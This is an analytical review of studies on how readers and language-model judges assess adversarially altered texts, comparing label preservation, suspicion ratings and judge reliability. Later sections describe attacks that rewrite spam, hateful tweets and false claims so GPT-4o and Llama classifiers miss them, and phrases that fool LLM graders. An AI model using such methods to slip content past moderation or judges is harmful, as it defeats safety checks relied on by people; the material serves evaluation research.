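Readers can still give an altered text the right label when it has lost part of its meaning or looks as if a machine had tampered with it. Two studies of English reviews measured how often each happens. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked readers for the label, for signs of tampering and for several possible causes of suspicion, while Tonni and colleagues asked them to rate suspicion on a five-point scale. The two studies' results differ on how suspicious altered texts look and which attacks look worst.

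### How much the attacks change readers' labels

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-level attacks from the TextAttack library against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on IMDB, Yelp and MR. The study used 3,168 adversarial examples of at most 50 words, drawn from 25,283 successful ones. It had 378 participants, 200 from the crowdsourcing site Prolific and the rest mainly from LinkedIn and university networks. Among all participants, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited proficiency.

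In the first part of the questionnaire, participants labelled texts as positive or negative without seeing another version. Their answers matched the dataset's label for 71.86 per cent of the altered texts and 88.78 per cent of the originals.

According to the paper's introduction, participants would put 28.14 per cent of the altered texts in a different class from the original, the figure people tend to quote. But participants also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22 per cent of the unaltered originals. As in Jia and Liang's test with crowdworkers, the attacks' own effect is the difference between the two figures, about 17 percentage points. The comparison is reasonably fair because the unaltered texts also came from reviews on which an attack had succeeded.

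The 17 points are a drop in readers' accuracy, which is not the same as the share of texts whose label changed. Suppose that an attack either leaves a review's sentiment alone or reverses it, and that participants misread 11.22 per cent of reviews in both cases. If a share r of the reviews are reversed, the expected accuracy is

0.8878 · (1 − r) + 0.1122 · r

This equals 0.7186 when r is 0.22, so 22 per cent of the altered texts would have the opposite sentiment. If the attacks instead made some reviews unintelligible and participants guessed their sentiment, 44 per cent would have to be unintelligible to produce the same drop. The questionnaire had no "cannot tell" option, so the answers do not show how much each kind of damage contributed to the drop.

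The effect differs greatly between attacks. In the next table, FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack, IGA and PSO are other evolutionary searches, and Kuleshov is a greedy attack named after its first author. Participants rated clarity from 1 (not clear) to 4 (very clear). Later, they saw the original beside the altered text and rated whether the alteration preserved the meaning, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

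| Texts | Label matches dataset | Called computer-altered | Clarity | Meaning preserved | Grammar errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – | – |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 | 47.0% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 | 43.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 | 50.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 | 34.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 | 48.0% |
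| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 | 55.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 | 39.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.7 | 29.0% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.7 | 16.4% |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.60 | 2.11 | 40.6% |

For the first four attacks, the label results do not differ significantly from those for the originals. The samples are small, so this does not prove that the attacks are harmless. IGA's figure, for example, comes from 88 judgements and has a margin of error of about seven points.

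Readers gave texts altered by BAE and CLARE their original label barely more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Both methods take their replacements from masked prediction, which can supply words with the opposite meaning. CLARE's texts had the fewest added errors and were the second clearest, yet readers disagreed with the original label on nearly half of them. Readers who see only the altered text have no reason to object to a fluent sentence whose meaning has been reversed.

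TextFooler shows the opposite pattern. Readers gave its altered reviews the original label almost as often as they did unaltered reviews, but on average they rated its preservation of meaning between "somehow" (2) and "almost" (3). These results help reconcile the 92 per cent label agreement that Jin and colleagues reported for TextFooler with the lukewarm ratings of meaning that Morris and colleagues collected, since a review can lose much of its content and still be recognisably positive.

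### What readers notice

Participants judged 60.3 per cent of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.4 per cent of the originals. Texts from all nine attacks looked significantly more suspicious than the originals, even when readers kept the label.

When participants suspected a text, they also marked the words they thought a program had changed, and they found 45.3 per cent of the changed words in those texts. They never marked words in texts they believed to be human-written, so the share of changed words found across all altered texts is lower. It would be about 27 per cent (0.603 × 0.453) if suspected texts had as many changed words as the others.

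When participants knew how many words an attack had changed, they found 52.4 per cent of them. Picking that many words at random would, on average, find a share of the changes equal to the share of words changed, which is one in five if 3 of 15 words were changed. Based on the published distribution of texts, guessing would find about 23 per cent. Participants therefore did more than twice as well as guessing, but they missed almost half of the changes even though they knew how many to look for.

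Dyrmishi and colleagues also report, to their surprise, that grammar errors made texts look less suspicious. As noted earlier, they appear to have counted the answers to "Does the text respect grammar rules?" backwards. With the answers counted correctly, grammar errors make texts look more suspicious, as one would expect. Participants suspected 73.0 per cent of the altered texts they judged ungrammatical, 44.6 per cent of those they judged grammatical and 63.6 per cent of those they were unsure about.

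If "yes" means good grammar, readers found more errors in texts with more changed words, as LanguageTool did, and not fewer, as the paper says. But LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7 per cent of the altered texts, while participants who saw both versions reported added errors in 40.6 per cent.

The clearer participants found an altered text, the less often they suspected that it had been altered. They suspected 86.8 per cent of the altered texts they rated "not clear", 75.7 per cent of the "barely clear", 56.7 per cent of the "almost clear" and 25.5 per cent of the "very clear". The last figure is only four percentage points above the rate for original texts. Part of this link may come from the questionnaire, since participants rated clarity just before answering the question about alteration and may have tried to be consistent.

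Texts with more changed words looked more suspicious, were less clear and preserved less of the original's meaning. However, the number of changes did not correlate significantly with how often readers kept the label. An attack can reverse a review's sentiment with one well-placed word, as Xu and colleagues' results for HotFlip also suggest.

The 60.3 per cent probably overstates how suspicious an attack's ordinary output looks, because suspicion rises with the share of words changed and the sample contains unusually heavy alterations. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately spread the texts over eight bands, from at most 5 per cent of words changed up to 40 per cent. In the first part, 63 per cent of the judgements were about texts with more than 20 per cent of their words changed, and for TextFooler the share was 78 per cent. By comparison, TextFooler changed 18.9 per cent of the words on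 average when Morris and colleagues ran it on MR. The sampling also makes FGA and IGA look better than the other attacks, since these two never change more than a fifth of the words.

Readers' language proficiency made little difference to their labels, which matched the dataset's for 70.7 to 72.6 per cent of the altered texts across the three proficiency groups. Readers with professional proficiency suspected alteration in 64.6 per cent of the altered texts, compared with 57.0 per cent for native speakers and 54.8 per cent for readers with limited proficiency. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe this as higher accuracy, but they do not report how often each group suspected alteration in the original texts, so the professional group may have been more suspicious of all texts.

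### Suspicion on a five-point scale

Morris and colleagues proposed calling a text non-suspicious if no more than a chosen share of judges identify it as altered. Tonni and colleagues object that yes-or-no judgements hide differences of degree. "Gaced with the kind of social texture" could be a human typo for "graced", while TextFooler's version of the same review, "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", is much harder to attribute to a person.

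They attacked a BERT classifier on MR with the genetic attack, TextFooler, BAE and Pruthi, which misspells words. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 3,015 sentences one at a time, from 1 (almost certainly human) to 5 (almost certainly altered). Each batch had equal numbers of original sentences and sentences from each of the four attacks, so four fifths of the sentences were altered. No batch contained two versions of the same sentence.

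| Texts | Mean rating | Rated 1 | Rated 4 or 5 | Disagreement δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 | 39% | 17% | 0.50 |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 | 34% | 21% | 0.59 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 35% | 21% | 0.61 |
| Pruthi (misspellings) | 2.55 | 24% | 30% | 0.64 |
| BAE | 2.68 | 25% | 35% | 0.71 |

Every mean is below 3, the rating for "uncertain", so on average raters leaned towards a human author, even for BAE. The differences between the originals, the genetic attack and TextFooler fell just short of statistical significance, but raters were clearly more suspicious of BAE and the misspellings.

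To measure agreement, Tonni and colleagues collected three ratings for each of 315 sentences. For a sentence with C ratings, the disagreement is the average distance from the median rating:

δᵢ = (1/C) · Σ |median − rating|

Ratings of 1, 2 and 4 have a median of 2. Their distances from it are 1, 0 and 2, so the mean distance, δᵢ, is 1. With three raters, δᵢ can range from 0 to 1.33, the maximum being reached when one person answers 1 and another 5. It averaged 0.61 over all the sentences. Tonni and colleagues describe this as a little under halfway to maximal disagreement and infer that people share some intuition about what looks suspicious.

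Random answers are a better benchmark than maximal disagreement, which even careless raters would seldom reach. If three people picked ratings at random, using each of the five ratings as often as it occurs in the whole dataset, δ would average about 0.70. The raters' δ of 0.61 is only 13 per cent lower. Careless crowdworkers do not seem to be the main reason for the disagreement, because three of the researchers' colleagues, all native speakers, disagreed slightly more, with a δ of 0.65 on 75 sentences. A single rating is therefore weak evidence about a sentence, but the averages over 603 sentences of each type are much more reliable.

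Raters may also judge differently if they are told how common altered texts are. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told raters, correctly, that most of the sentences were altered. The mean rating rose from 2.05 to 2.42 for originals and from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered sentences, while the ranking of the attacks barely changed. Raters became more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart, since the gap between the means shrank from 0.37 to 0.22. Telling raters, falsely, that most sentences were original made them slightly less suspicious.

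The automatic similarity scores that attacks use as constraints had almost no relation to these ratings. The correlation with suspicion was −0.094 for BERTScore's F1, −0.057 for BLEU and −0.138 for BLEURT, a learned measure that had the strongest correlation of the eleven tested. Even BLEURT accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation. Noisy ratings lower any correlation, but we would also expect a weak one because the scores compare the altered text with an original that the raters never saw, and a sentence can differ from its original without looking odd.

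### Predicting suspicion and using it as a constraint

Since existing scores do not track suspicion, Tonni and colleagues trained a predictor on the ratings. It averages the outputs of two models:

1. BERT, fine-tuned on the sentences, predicts a rating from the wording.
2. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts a rating from 322 numbers. These are 300 values from word embeddings, 18 from programs that detect adversarial texts, two from grammar checkers, the share of changed words and a suspicion score from GPT-4.

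On the 315 sentences with three ratings, the median rating correlated at 0.396 with the first model's predictions, 0.456 with the second's and 0.515 with the average of the two. That average accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation in the median rating, far more than any similarity score does. The predictor worked best on originals (0.50) and misspellings (0.49), less well on TextFooler (0.37), and worst on BAE (0.15), the attack with the most suspicious output.

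The researchers then added the predictor to TextFooler as a constraint that rejects any text with a predicted rating above 2.5. They ran the constrained attack on the 61 TextFooler texts that had exceeded this limit. For 42 of them (69 per cent, though the paper gives 80.3), it found a version that the predictor rated less suspicious. The researchers excluded versions that the predictor rated implausibly far below the human original, which left 23 pairs.

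For each pair, five raters chose the version that looked more like human writing. The majority preferred the constrained version in 18 of the 23 pairs (78 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 58 to 90 per cent). On the five-point scale, the mean rating fell from 2.61 to 2.26, about the same as for TextFooler's texts in general.

One original review begins "the skirmishes for power waged among victims and predators". TextFooler changed this to "the intermingled for power waged among victims and predators", and the constrained attack produced "the struggles for power realized with victims and predators". All five raters preferred the constrained version. It reads better, but "realized with" does not mean "waged among", and the raters were not asked about meaning or labels. In another pair, the predictor scored "make chan's action sequences tedium" as less suspicious than the original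 wording with "boring", but three of the five raters preferred TextFooler's "uninspiring".

### Why the two studies disagree

Tonni and colleagues tried two cutoffs on their rating scale to compare their results with the yes-or-no answers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. Raters suspected 27 per cent of the altered texts if only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, and 71 per cent if every rating except 1 counts. Tonni and colleagues consider the second figure closer to the earlier study's 60.3 per cent, but that cutoff also counts most of the original texts as suspicious.

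| Study and cut | Originals suspected | Altered texts suspected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, yes or no | 21.4% | 60.3% | 38.9 points |
| Tonni and colleagues, ratings 4 and 5 | 17% | 27% | 10 points |
| Tonni and colleagues, ratings 2 to 5 | 61% | 71% | 10 points |

The gap is 10 points at either cutoff, so the choice of cutoff cannot explain why Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants were much better at telling altered texts from originals than Tonni and colleagues' raters.

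Morris and colleagues and Tonni and colleagues both tested TextFooler on MR sentences with Mechanical Turk workers, but their detection results differed. In the test by Morris and colleagues, judges suspected 57 per cent of the altered sentences and 19 per cent of the originals, which is close to Dyrmishi and colleagues' result. Tonni and colleagues found a gap of only four points. The kind of text and the source of the raters are therefore unlikely to be the main reasons for the difference.

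The number of changes is a better candidate. Tonni and colleagues report that TextFooler's sentences scored 0.922 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the original. For sentences of equal length, this implies that about 8 per cent of the words changed, less than half the share in Morris and colleagues' experiment and far below the share in most of Dyrmishi and colleagues' texts. However, the genetic attack changed the most words in Tonni and colleagues' study, about 12 per cent by the same calculation, and had the lowest mean suspicion of the four attacks, so the choice of replacements evidently matters too.

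The questions also differed. A person who has to answer "human" or "computer-altered" cannot record a slight doubt, while the scale offers "probably" on both sides and "uncertain" in the middle. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants had just judged each text's grammar and clarity, which may have drawn their attention to its faults. They also knew that the program replaced words. Tonni and colleagues told raters that characters might have changed as well, and a fifth of their sentences had misspellings. Those misspellings could have made an odd but correctly spelled word seem less suspicious. Nobody has asked people both questions about the same texts, so the size of these effects is unknown.

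The studies also differ on whether TextFooler or BAE produces more suspicious texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants suspected 61.5 per cent of TextFooler's texts and 50.6 per cent of BAE's. Tonni and colleagues' raters found BAE's more suspicious, with 35 per cent of its ratings at 4 or 5, against 21 per cent of TextFooler's. Chance may have contributed to the first difference, which is only just larger than its margin of error of about nine points, but the second is too large for that. The heavier alterations in the first study could also have raised suspicion of TextFooler's texts more than of BAE's, if TextFooler's grammatical errors accumulate while BAE's replacements still fit their sentences. This is a guess, and Tonni and colleagues say that they do not know the reason.

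### Ratings with the original in view

In a follow-up study, *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025), raters saw TextFooler's output beside the original, with the changed words in colour. They rated how close the two texts were, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average was 2.94 for 603 pairs from MR and 2.82 for 1,800 pairs from Trustpilot, a customer review site. The raters disagreed as much as before, with a δ of 0.61 on MR and 0.62 on Trustpilot, so the absence of the original does not explain the earlier disagreement about suspicion.

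The classifier attacked on Trustpilot reviews predicted whether the reviewer was a man or a woman. The correct label is a fact about the reviewer, so editing the review cannot change it and readers cannot check it by reading. Measuring how close the edited review is to the original avoids this problem, but does not test whether readers keep the label.

Tonni and colleagues suspected that three kinds of change look especially odd.

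| Kind of change | Example | Pairs | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed name | "the us and china" to "the us and porcelain" | 100 | 3.12 |
| A word form that does not fit | "technical" to "technician" | 598 | 2.84 |
| A foreign word | "bill" to "lois" (French for "laws") | 22 | 2.78 |
| All pairs | – | 1,800 | 2.82 |

Only changed names had a statistically significant effect, and together the three kinds explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

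The researchers nevertheless added constraints against all three and reran TextFooler on the 449 pairs rated 4 or 5. Ratings improved for 247 of them. This is weak evidence that the constraints help, because pairs picked for their bad ratings tend to get better ones the second time even if nothing changes. If the new ratings had followed the distribution of the first ones, about 354 would have improved. Rating the unchanged pairs again would have provided a proper comparison. The reported fall in the average rating from 2.82 to 2.54 is also weak evidence, because the new average uses the constrained version only where its rating had improved.

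### Other tasks and languages

Both main studies cover only English sentiment and rely largely on people recruited online. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that their results may not apply to longer texts, to more formal language such as journalism, or to attacks that insert or delete words. Studies of other tasks are less comprehensive and often have readers judge meaning instead of labelling the text or saying whether they suspect it was altered.

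*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested its attack on film reviews from IMDB and news topics from AG News. Raters were only 2 per cent less accurate on the altered IMDB reviews than on the originals. They noticed the changes more on AG News, where the attack had replaced a larger share of the words. When raters scored the similarity of two identical texts, the average was 4.96 for news items but only 4.13 for the longer film reviews, so people may not notice whether two long texts are identical or differ by one word.

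Attacks seem to damage meaning much more in texts that make factual claims. At CheckThat! 2024, a competition in attacking misinformation detectors, people judged whether altered texts preserved the original meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that only 11 per cent of its team's texts did. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that 7 per cent of another team's texts preserved the meaning, 63 per cent changed it and 30 per cent were nonsensical. This second sample was unusually hard because 96 per cent of its texts targeted a model with adversarial training, which may take more drastic changes to fool. The team attributes the changed meanings to masked prediction and much of the nonsense to deleting words.

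The OpenFact team expected better results because its automatic scores were high. The team points out that the scoring program, BLEURT, splits a long text into sentences and averages their similarities, whereas people judge the text as a whole. Reversing the meaning of one sentence in a long article therefore barely lowers the score.

Natural wording and preserved meaning can also conflict. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) had linguists compare two altered versions of 199 texts, asking separately which one kept the meaning better and which sounded more authentic. In an example from the instructions, "save" may sound more natural than "knock" as a replacement for "destroy" even though it reverses the meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues' results show the same conflict for BAE and CLARE.

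The standard for naturalness depends on the kind of text. For toxic messages, *TaeBench* (2024) told annotators to accept anything a person could plausibly have written, including internet language that breaks standard grammar. A misspelling that would stand out in a news report can therefore pass as natural in an insult.

Studies in other languages mostly have raters judge grammar and similarity, as older studies did. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) had linguists and non-linguists rate 150 altered texts for both. *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (2024) altered letters in several Indian languages and asked three native speakers of each to rate 50 sentences. Swapping letters that sound or look alike gave scores much closer to the originals' than swapping letters at random. Raters listened to recordings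 of the sound-based changes, so those scores measure how similar the sentences sounded, not whether a reader would notice the altered spelling.

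## Language models as judges of preserved meaning

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to collect for an attack that tries hundreds of candidates for each text, so some researchers use a large language model to judge whether the meaning is preserved. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this works much better than the older measures. One sentence calls a project "a complete success, exceeding all expectations" and the other "a complete failure, falling short of all expectations". The pair has a BERTScore of 0.96 and a USE cosine of 0.82, but GPT-4o, released in 2024, rates their similarity at 1 out of 10.

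A language model used to assess whether an adversarial text preserves the original's meaning is called a judge. It reads both texts, describes the difference and gives a score. Researchers can use the score after an attack, to count how many of its successes preserved the meaning, or during the attack, to reject low-scoring candidates. Zhou and colleagues tried both uses in 2024.

### Recounting an attack's successes

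Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original and the altered text with the changed words in double square brackets. They asked for an analysis of at most 50 words, followed by a score from 1 (completely different meaning) to 5 (identical meaning). Marking the changes suits word substitution better than paraphrases that rebuild the whole sentence.

The prompts also contained scored examples. Changing "little enthusiasm" to "much enthusiasm" scores 1. Changing "the lady and the duke" to "the woman and the duke" scores 5, although the original phrase is the title of the film under review. The reviewer's opinion is intact, so "identical meaning" on this scale evidently allows some factual errors.

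In a pilot study, people and GPT-4 each judged the output of five attacks. The last two columns give the success rate after removing the texts that each of them considered invalid.

| Attack | Average BERTScore | Recorded success | Success by human judgement | Success by GPT-4's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 95.7 | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| PWWS | 94.7 | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | 95.3 | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
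| TextFooler | 96.0 | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| BAE | 95.1 | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

Human annotators judged 56 per cent of A2T's successful texts valid, compared with 18 per cent of TextFooler's and 12 per cent of BAE's. The three attacks' average BERTScores differ by little more than one point, and TextFooler's is the highest. Hauser and colleagues had estimated that only about 4 per cent of TextFooler's texts and 1 per cent of BAE's were valid, but they rejected any text with an unacceptable substitution.

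The result for BAE may come from a version of the attack with unusually loose constraints. In their later experiments, Zhou and colleagues recorded a success rate of 96.8 per cent for BAE against BERT on AG News, while Hauser and colleagues had recorded 14.3 per cent with the TextAttack library's version. A gap that large suggests the two studies ran BAE with different similarity constraints.

GPT-4's counts are within seven points of the human ones and rank the attacks in almost the same order. The counts are useful evidence for comparing attacks, but they do not show that GPT-4 and the people accepted the same texts. GPT-4 could wrongly accept ten texts, wrongly reject ten others, and still reach the correct total.

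### A smaller judge trained on GPT-4's scores

Querying GPT-4 for every candidate would make an attack very expensive, so Zhou and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a small open model with 1.1 billion parameters, to imitate GPT-4's judgements.

1. They took 15,300 texts from AG News, IMDB, MR, SST-2 and Yelp, and attacked BERT on them with TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack. This produced 13,797 successful adversarial examples.
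2. GPT-4 wrote an explanation and a score for each pair of texts.
3. They trained TinyLlama on about 12,000 of the pairs and kept the other 1,700 for validation.

The training maximises the average of

log P(e, s | instruction, x, x′)

where e is GPT-4's explanation and s is its score. The model learns to write the explanation first, so its score can depend on what it has just written. Without this training, TinyLlama could hardly follow the instructions at all.

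Long texts take more work to attack and label, so most of the sampled pairs are short. About 79 per cent of the pairs come from MR and SST-2, and only 198 come from IMDB. The training data also contain no output from BAE, A2T or the genetic attack, although the researchers later used the small judge to score all three.

The judge's score goes into a revised success rate:

ASR_ε = (successful texts with a score of at least ε) / (inputs that the model originally classified correctly)

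If an attack fools a model on 940 of the 1,000 texts the model had classified correctly, and 160 of the altered texts score at least 3, the ordinary success rate is 94 per cent and ASR₃ is 16 per cent. TextFooler's results against BERT on MR are close to these figures.

| Attack on MR | Recorded success | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 71.8% | 54.0% | 19.6% | 2.35 |
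| Genetic attack (faster version) | 87.1% | 57.1% | 20.9% | 2.22 |
| PWWS | 79.8% | 44.8% | 18.4% | 2.17 |
| TextFooler | 93.9% | 50.3% | 16.0% | 1.95 |
| BAE | 96.3% | 27.0% | 4.9% | 1.44 |

Zhou and colleagues repeated the count for three victim models and five datasets, and the average score was below 3 in every case. BAE always ranked last, which matches the low ratings people gave its texts in earlier studies.

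The size of the correction depends heavily on the threshold. TextFooler's success rate on MR is 50.3 per cent with a threshold of 2 and 16.0 per cent with a threshold of 3. Zhou and colleagues say that researchers can tune the threshold, and report results for several. One of their sample judgements shows that even a threshold of 3 can be too lenient. An attack changed "far more witty than it is wise" to "not more funny than it is wise", which reverses the comparison. The written analysis describes the comparison as distorted but the essence as "slightly altered", and the pair gets a 3.

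The scores also measure whether the meaning is preserved rather than the label. A news item can keep its topic when its facts change, so the revised success rate understates how often an attack on a topic classifier exposes a real misclassification. On AG News, at most 11.2 per cent of attacks on BERT produced a text with a score of 3 or more, compared with up to 20.9 per cent on MR.

Across the whole dataset, the validity scores had a weak rank correlation with the older similarity measures, at 0.27 for BERTScore and 0.23 for USE. The correlation with BERTScore was 0.69 on IMDB but only 0.16 on SST-2. The judge therefore makes distinctions that the older measures do not, but only human ratings can show whether those distinctions are correct.

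### Filtering candidates during the attack

When used as a filter, the small judge scores each candidate before the attack queries the victim model. The next table gives the results on MR, averaged over the attacks A2T, BAE, PWWS and TextFooler. GPT-4 checked the successful adversarial texts afterwards.

| Constraint | Success rate | Success after GPT-4's check | Share of successes GPT-4 accepted | Seconds per success |
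|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacks' own | 86.2% | 25.6% | 30% | 2.9 |
| USE of at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% | 50% | 3.4 |
| USE of at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 74% | 7.3 |
| BERTScore of at least 0.95 | 22.9% | 9.1% | 40% | 8.1 |
| Judge's score of at least 2 | 74.1% | 27.1% | 37% | 26.7 |
| Judge's score of at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 72% | 34.1 |
| Judge's score of at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 81% | 64.9 |

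GPT-4 accepts nearly three quarters of the successes from attacks that use either a strict USE threshold or a judge's score of at least 3. With the judge, however, the attacks found almost eleven times as many texts that GPT-4 accepted, because a strict USE threshold also rejects most of the good substitutions. The judge made the attacks about twelve times slower than they were with their own constraints.

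Filtering candidates with the judge during the search also raised the rate of accepted successes above the attacks' original 25.6 per cent, because a filtered attack keeps searching after it rejects a bad text. For TextFooler on MR, 58.0 per cent of attacks produced a text scoring at least 3 when the judge filtered candidates, compared with 16.0 per cent when it scored the finished texts.

Some of that increase is probably false. Suppose a judge accepts 5 per cent of bad candidates. If a search shows it 20 bad candidates that would fool the victim model, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A judge can therefore be accurate on an ordinary sample and still let many bad texts through when an attack searches for them. Zhou and colleagues also ran the small judge at a high "temperature" setting, which makes its scores more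 random.

The small judge learned from GPT-4's scores and is likely to make the same mistakes, so GPT-4's check does not establish how large the problem is. Zhou and colleagues report no human ratings of the filtered texts, and the examples they print are mixed. TextFooler alone changed "the greatest movie ever" to "the worst movie ever", while the filtered attack produced "the noblest movie ever", which is still praise. But in a Yelp review, the filtered version of BAE changed "it really wasn't worth seeing" to "it almost wasn't needed seeing", which is ungrammatical and no longer clearly means that the show was bad.

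### How closely the judges matched people

The case for both judges rests on a comparison with human scores.

| Compared | Same score | Within one point | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people | 72% | 99% | 0.28 |
| Small judge and people | 86% | 99% | 0.15 |
| Small judge and GPT-4 | 66% | 97% | 0.39 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise the 99 per cent, but agreement within one point is a weak requirement on a five-point scale. Two people who picked scores independently and at random, with all five scores equally likely, would meet it 52 per cent of the time (13 of 25 combinations).

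Chance agreement would be higher still for scores that bunch at the low end, as these do. The small judge gave a 1 to about 46 per cent of TextFooler's successful texts on MR and a 2 to about 37 per cent. Two raters drawing scores at random from that distribution would be within one point of each other at least 69 per cent of the time and would match exactly about 36 per cent of the time. A one-point difference also matters in practice, since it separates a success rate of 50.3 per cent from one of 16.0 per cent.

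The exact matches are better evidence. If chance would produce exact matches 36 per cent of the time, GPT-4's 72 per cent is (0.72 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 56 per cent, of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is only an illustration, because Zhou and colleagues do not report how many pairs the human raters scored or how the scores were distributed. The result suggests that GPT-4 is a useful but imperfect substitute for these raters.

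The raters were five of the paper's authors, who worked from the same prompt as GPT-4, including its definition of each score and its example of a text that deserves a 1. People who knew nothing about the project might have agreed with GPT-4 less. The instructions also told the raters to judge "without considering answer lengths", so they may have seen the models' written answers, which could have influenced their scores. The paper does not report how well the five agreed with one another, so there is no rate of agreement between humans to compare with the 72 per cent.

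Zhou and colleagues add that a Mann–Whitney test found no significant difference between GPT-4's scores and the human ones. This test compares the two sets of scores as groups, without pairing the scores given to the same text. If GPT-4 scored five texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a person scored them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the test would find no difference because both sets contain the same scores, even though the two disagreed about four of the texts.

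It is also odd that the small judge matched people's ratings more often than GPT-4 did, since it learned only from GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues credit the specialised training. They may be right, because GPT-4 ran at a high temperature, which makes scores noisier, and training on thousands of noisy scores can average out some of the noise. But without the number of rated pairs, we cannot tell whether the difference is more than chance.

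A more informative test would report the judge's errors at the threshold that the study uses. Let v be the true share of valid texts, t the share of valid texts that the judge accepts, and f the share of invalid texts that it accepts. The share of all texts that it accepts is then

a = v · t + (1 − v) · f

Suppose that 15 per cent of an attack's texts are valid and that the judge is right about 90 per cent of both kinds, so t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. It accepts 0.135 + 0.085 = 22 per cent of the texts, and almost four in ten of those are invalid. A researcher who has measured t and f on a sample with human ratings can correct the count with

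v = (a − f) / (t − f)

which here gives (0.22 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.15. When few texts are valid, even a small f inflates the count considerably, so f is the more important number to measure. Zhou and colleagues report neither.

### When the victim model is also the judge

Newer attacks let a language model rewrite the whole text, so there are no pairs of words to compare. Sultana and colleagues attack GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on spam, hateful tweets, toxic comments and false political claims. In the main version of their attack, a language model first explains why the target flagged the text. It then writes instructions for disguising the text, follows them, and scores the result for similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the target still flags the text or the score is too low, the cycle repeats, up to eight times. Usually the same model performs all these steps and is also the target.

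The similarity threshold on the ten-point scale is 7 for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama-3-70B. Llama scored dissimilar texts 1 or 2 and similar ones 6 or more, so any threshold from 3 to 6 gives the same result. Its scores are therefore closer to yes-or-no answers than to ratings on a ten-point scale.

With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 96.8 per cent of the hateful tweets. But in the printed example, the prompt includes instructions to keep the meaning and remove any hateful or offensive language, and the rewritten tweet replaces an insult with "this person". If the hostility is gone, the target may well be correct to label the tweet "not hateful". Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten tweets and comments looked less aggressive. They attribute this partly to language models being overly sensitive to slang and avoiding it when they rewrite a text.

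They also found other errors when they inspected the output by hand. Some rewritten spam messages were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them, yet Llama still gave them high scores. When rewriting false political claims, the rewriting model sometimes invented scenarios and still got a high score. One printed example changes the claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to say that he "supported" it. This weaker claim might be true, so the altered text may no longer count as false news.

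A successful attack is hard to interpret when the same model is both target and judge. The attack succeeds if the model labels the original tweet hateful and the altered one harmless, but also rates the two as similar in meaning. These answers are in tension, and it is unclear which is wrong. As the target, the model may have missed hostility that is still there, or as the judge, it may have overlooked the removal of that hostility. Only the first error is the kind the attack is meant to expose.

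Sultana and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4o wrote and judged the texts and Llama was the target. The attack succeeded on 93.1 per cent of the hateful tweets. Separating the judge from the target rules out some shared errors, but GPT-4o still scored its own rewrites, and no outside raters checked the scores.

An attacker can also target the judge directly. Sultana and colleagues cite *Is LLM-as-a-judge Robust?* (Raina et al., 2024), which searched a whole vocabulary for phrases that work as universal attacks on language models that grade text. Sultana and colleagues note that these phrases are often incoherent, so a perplexity filter can detect them. An attack that uses the judge as a constraint doesn't need such phrases, because it can keep rewriting the text until the judge gives a high enough score.

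### Judges in 2026

Later papers still often report a judge's scores without comparing them with human ratings of each text. In *Beyond Global Scalars*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 16,000 texts to test detectors of machine-written text. Six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote human texts by 36 methods. In a check of 2,000 pairs, GPT-4o's ratings of preserved meaning ranged from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5, and BERTScore ranged from 0.751 to 0.982.

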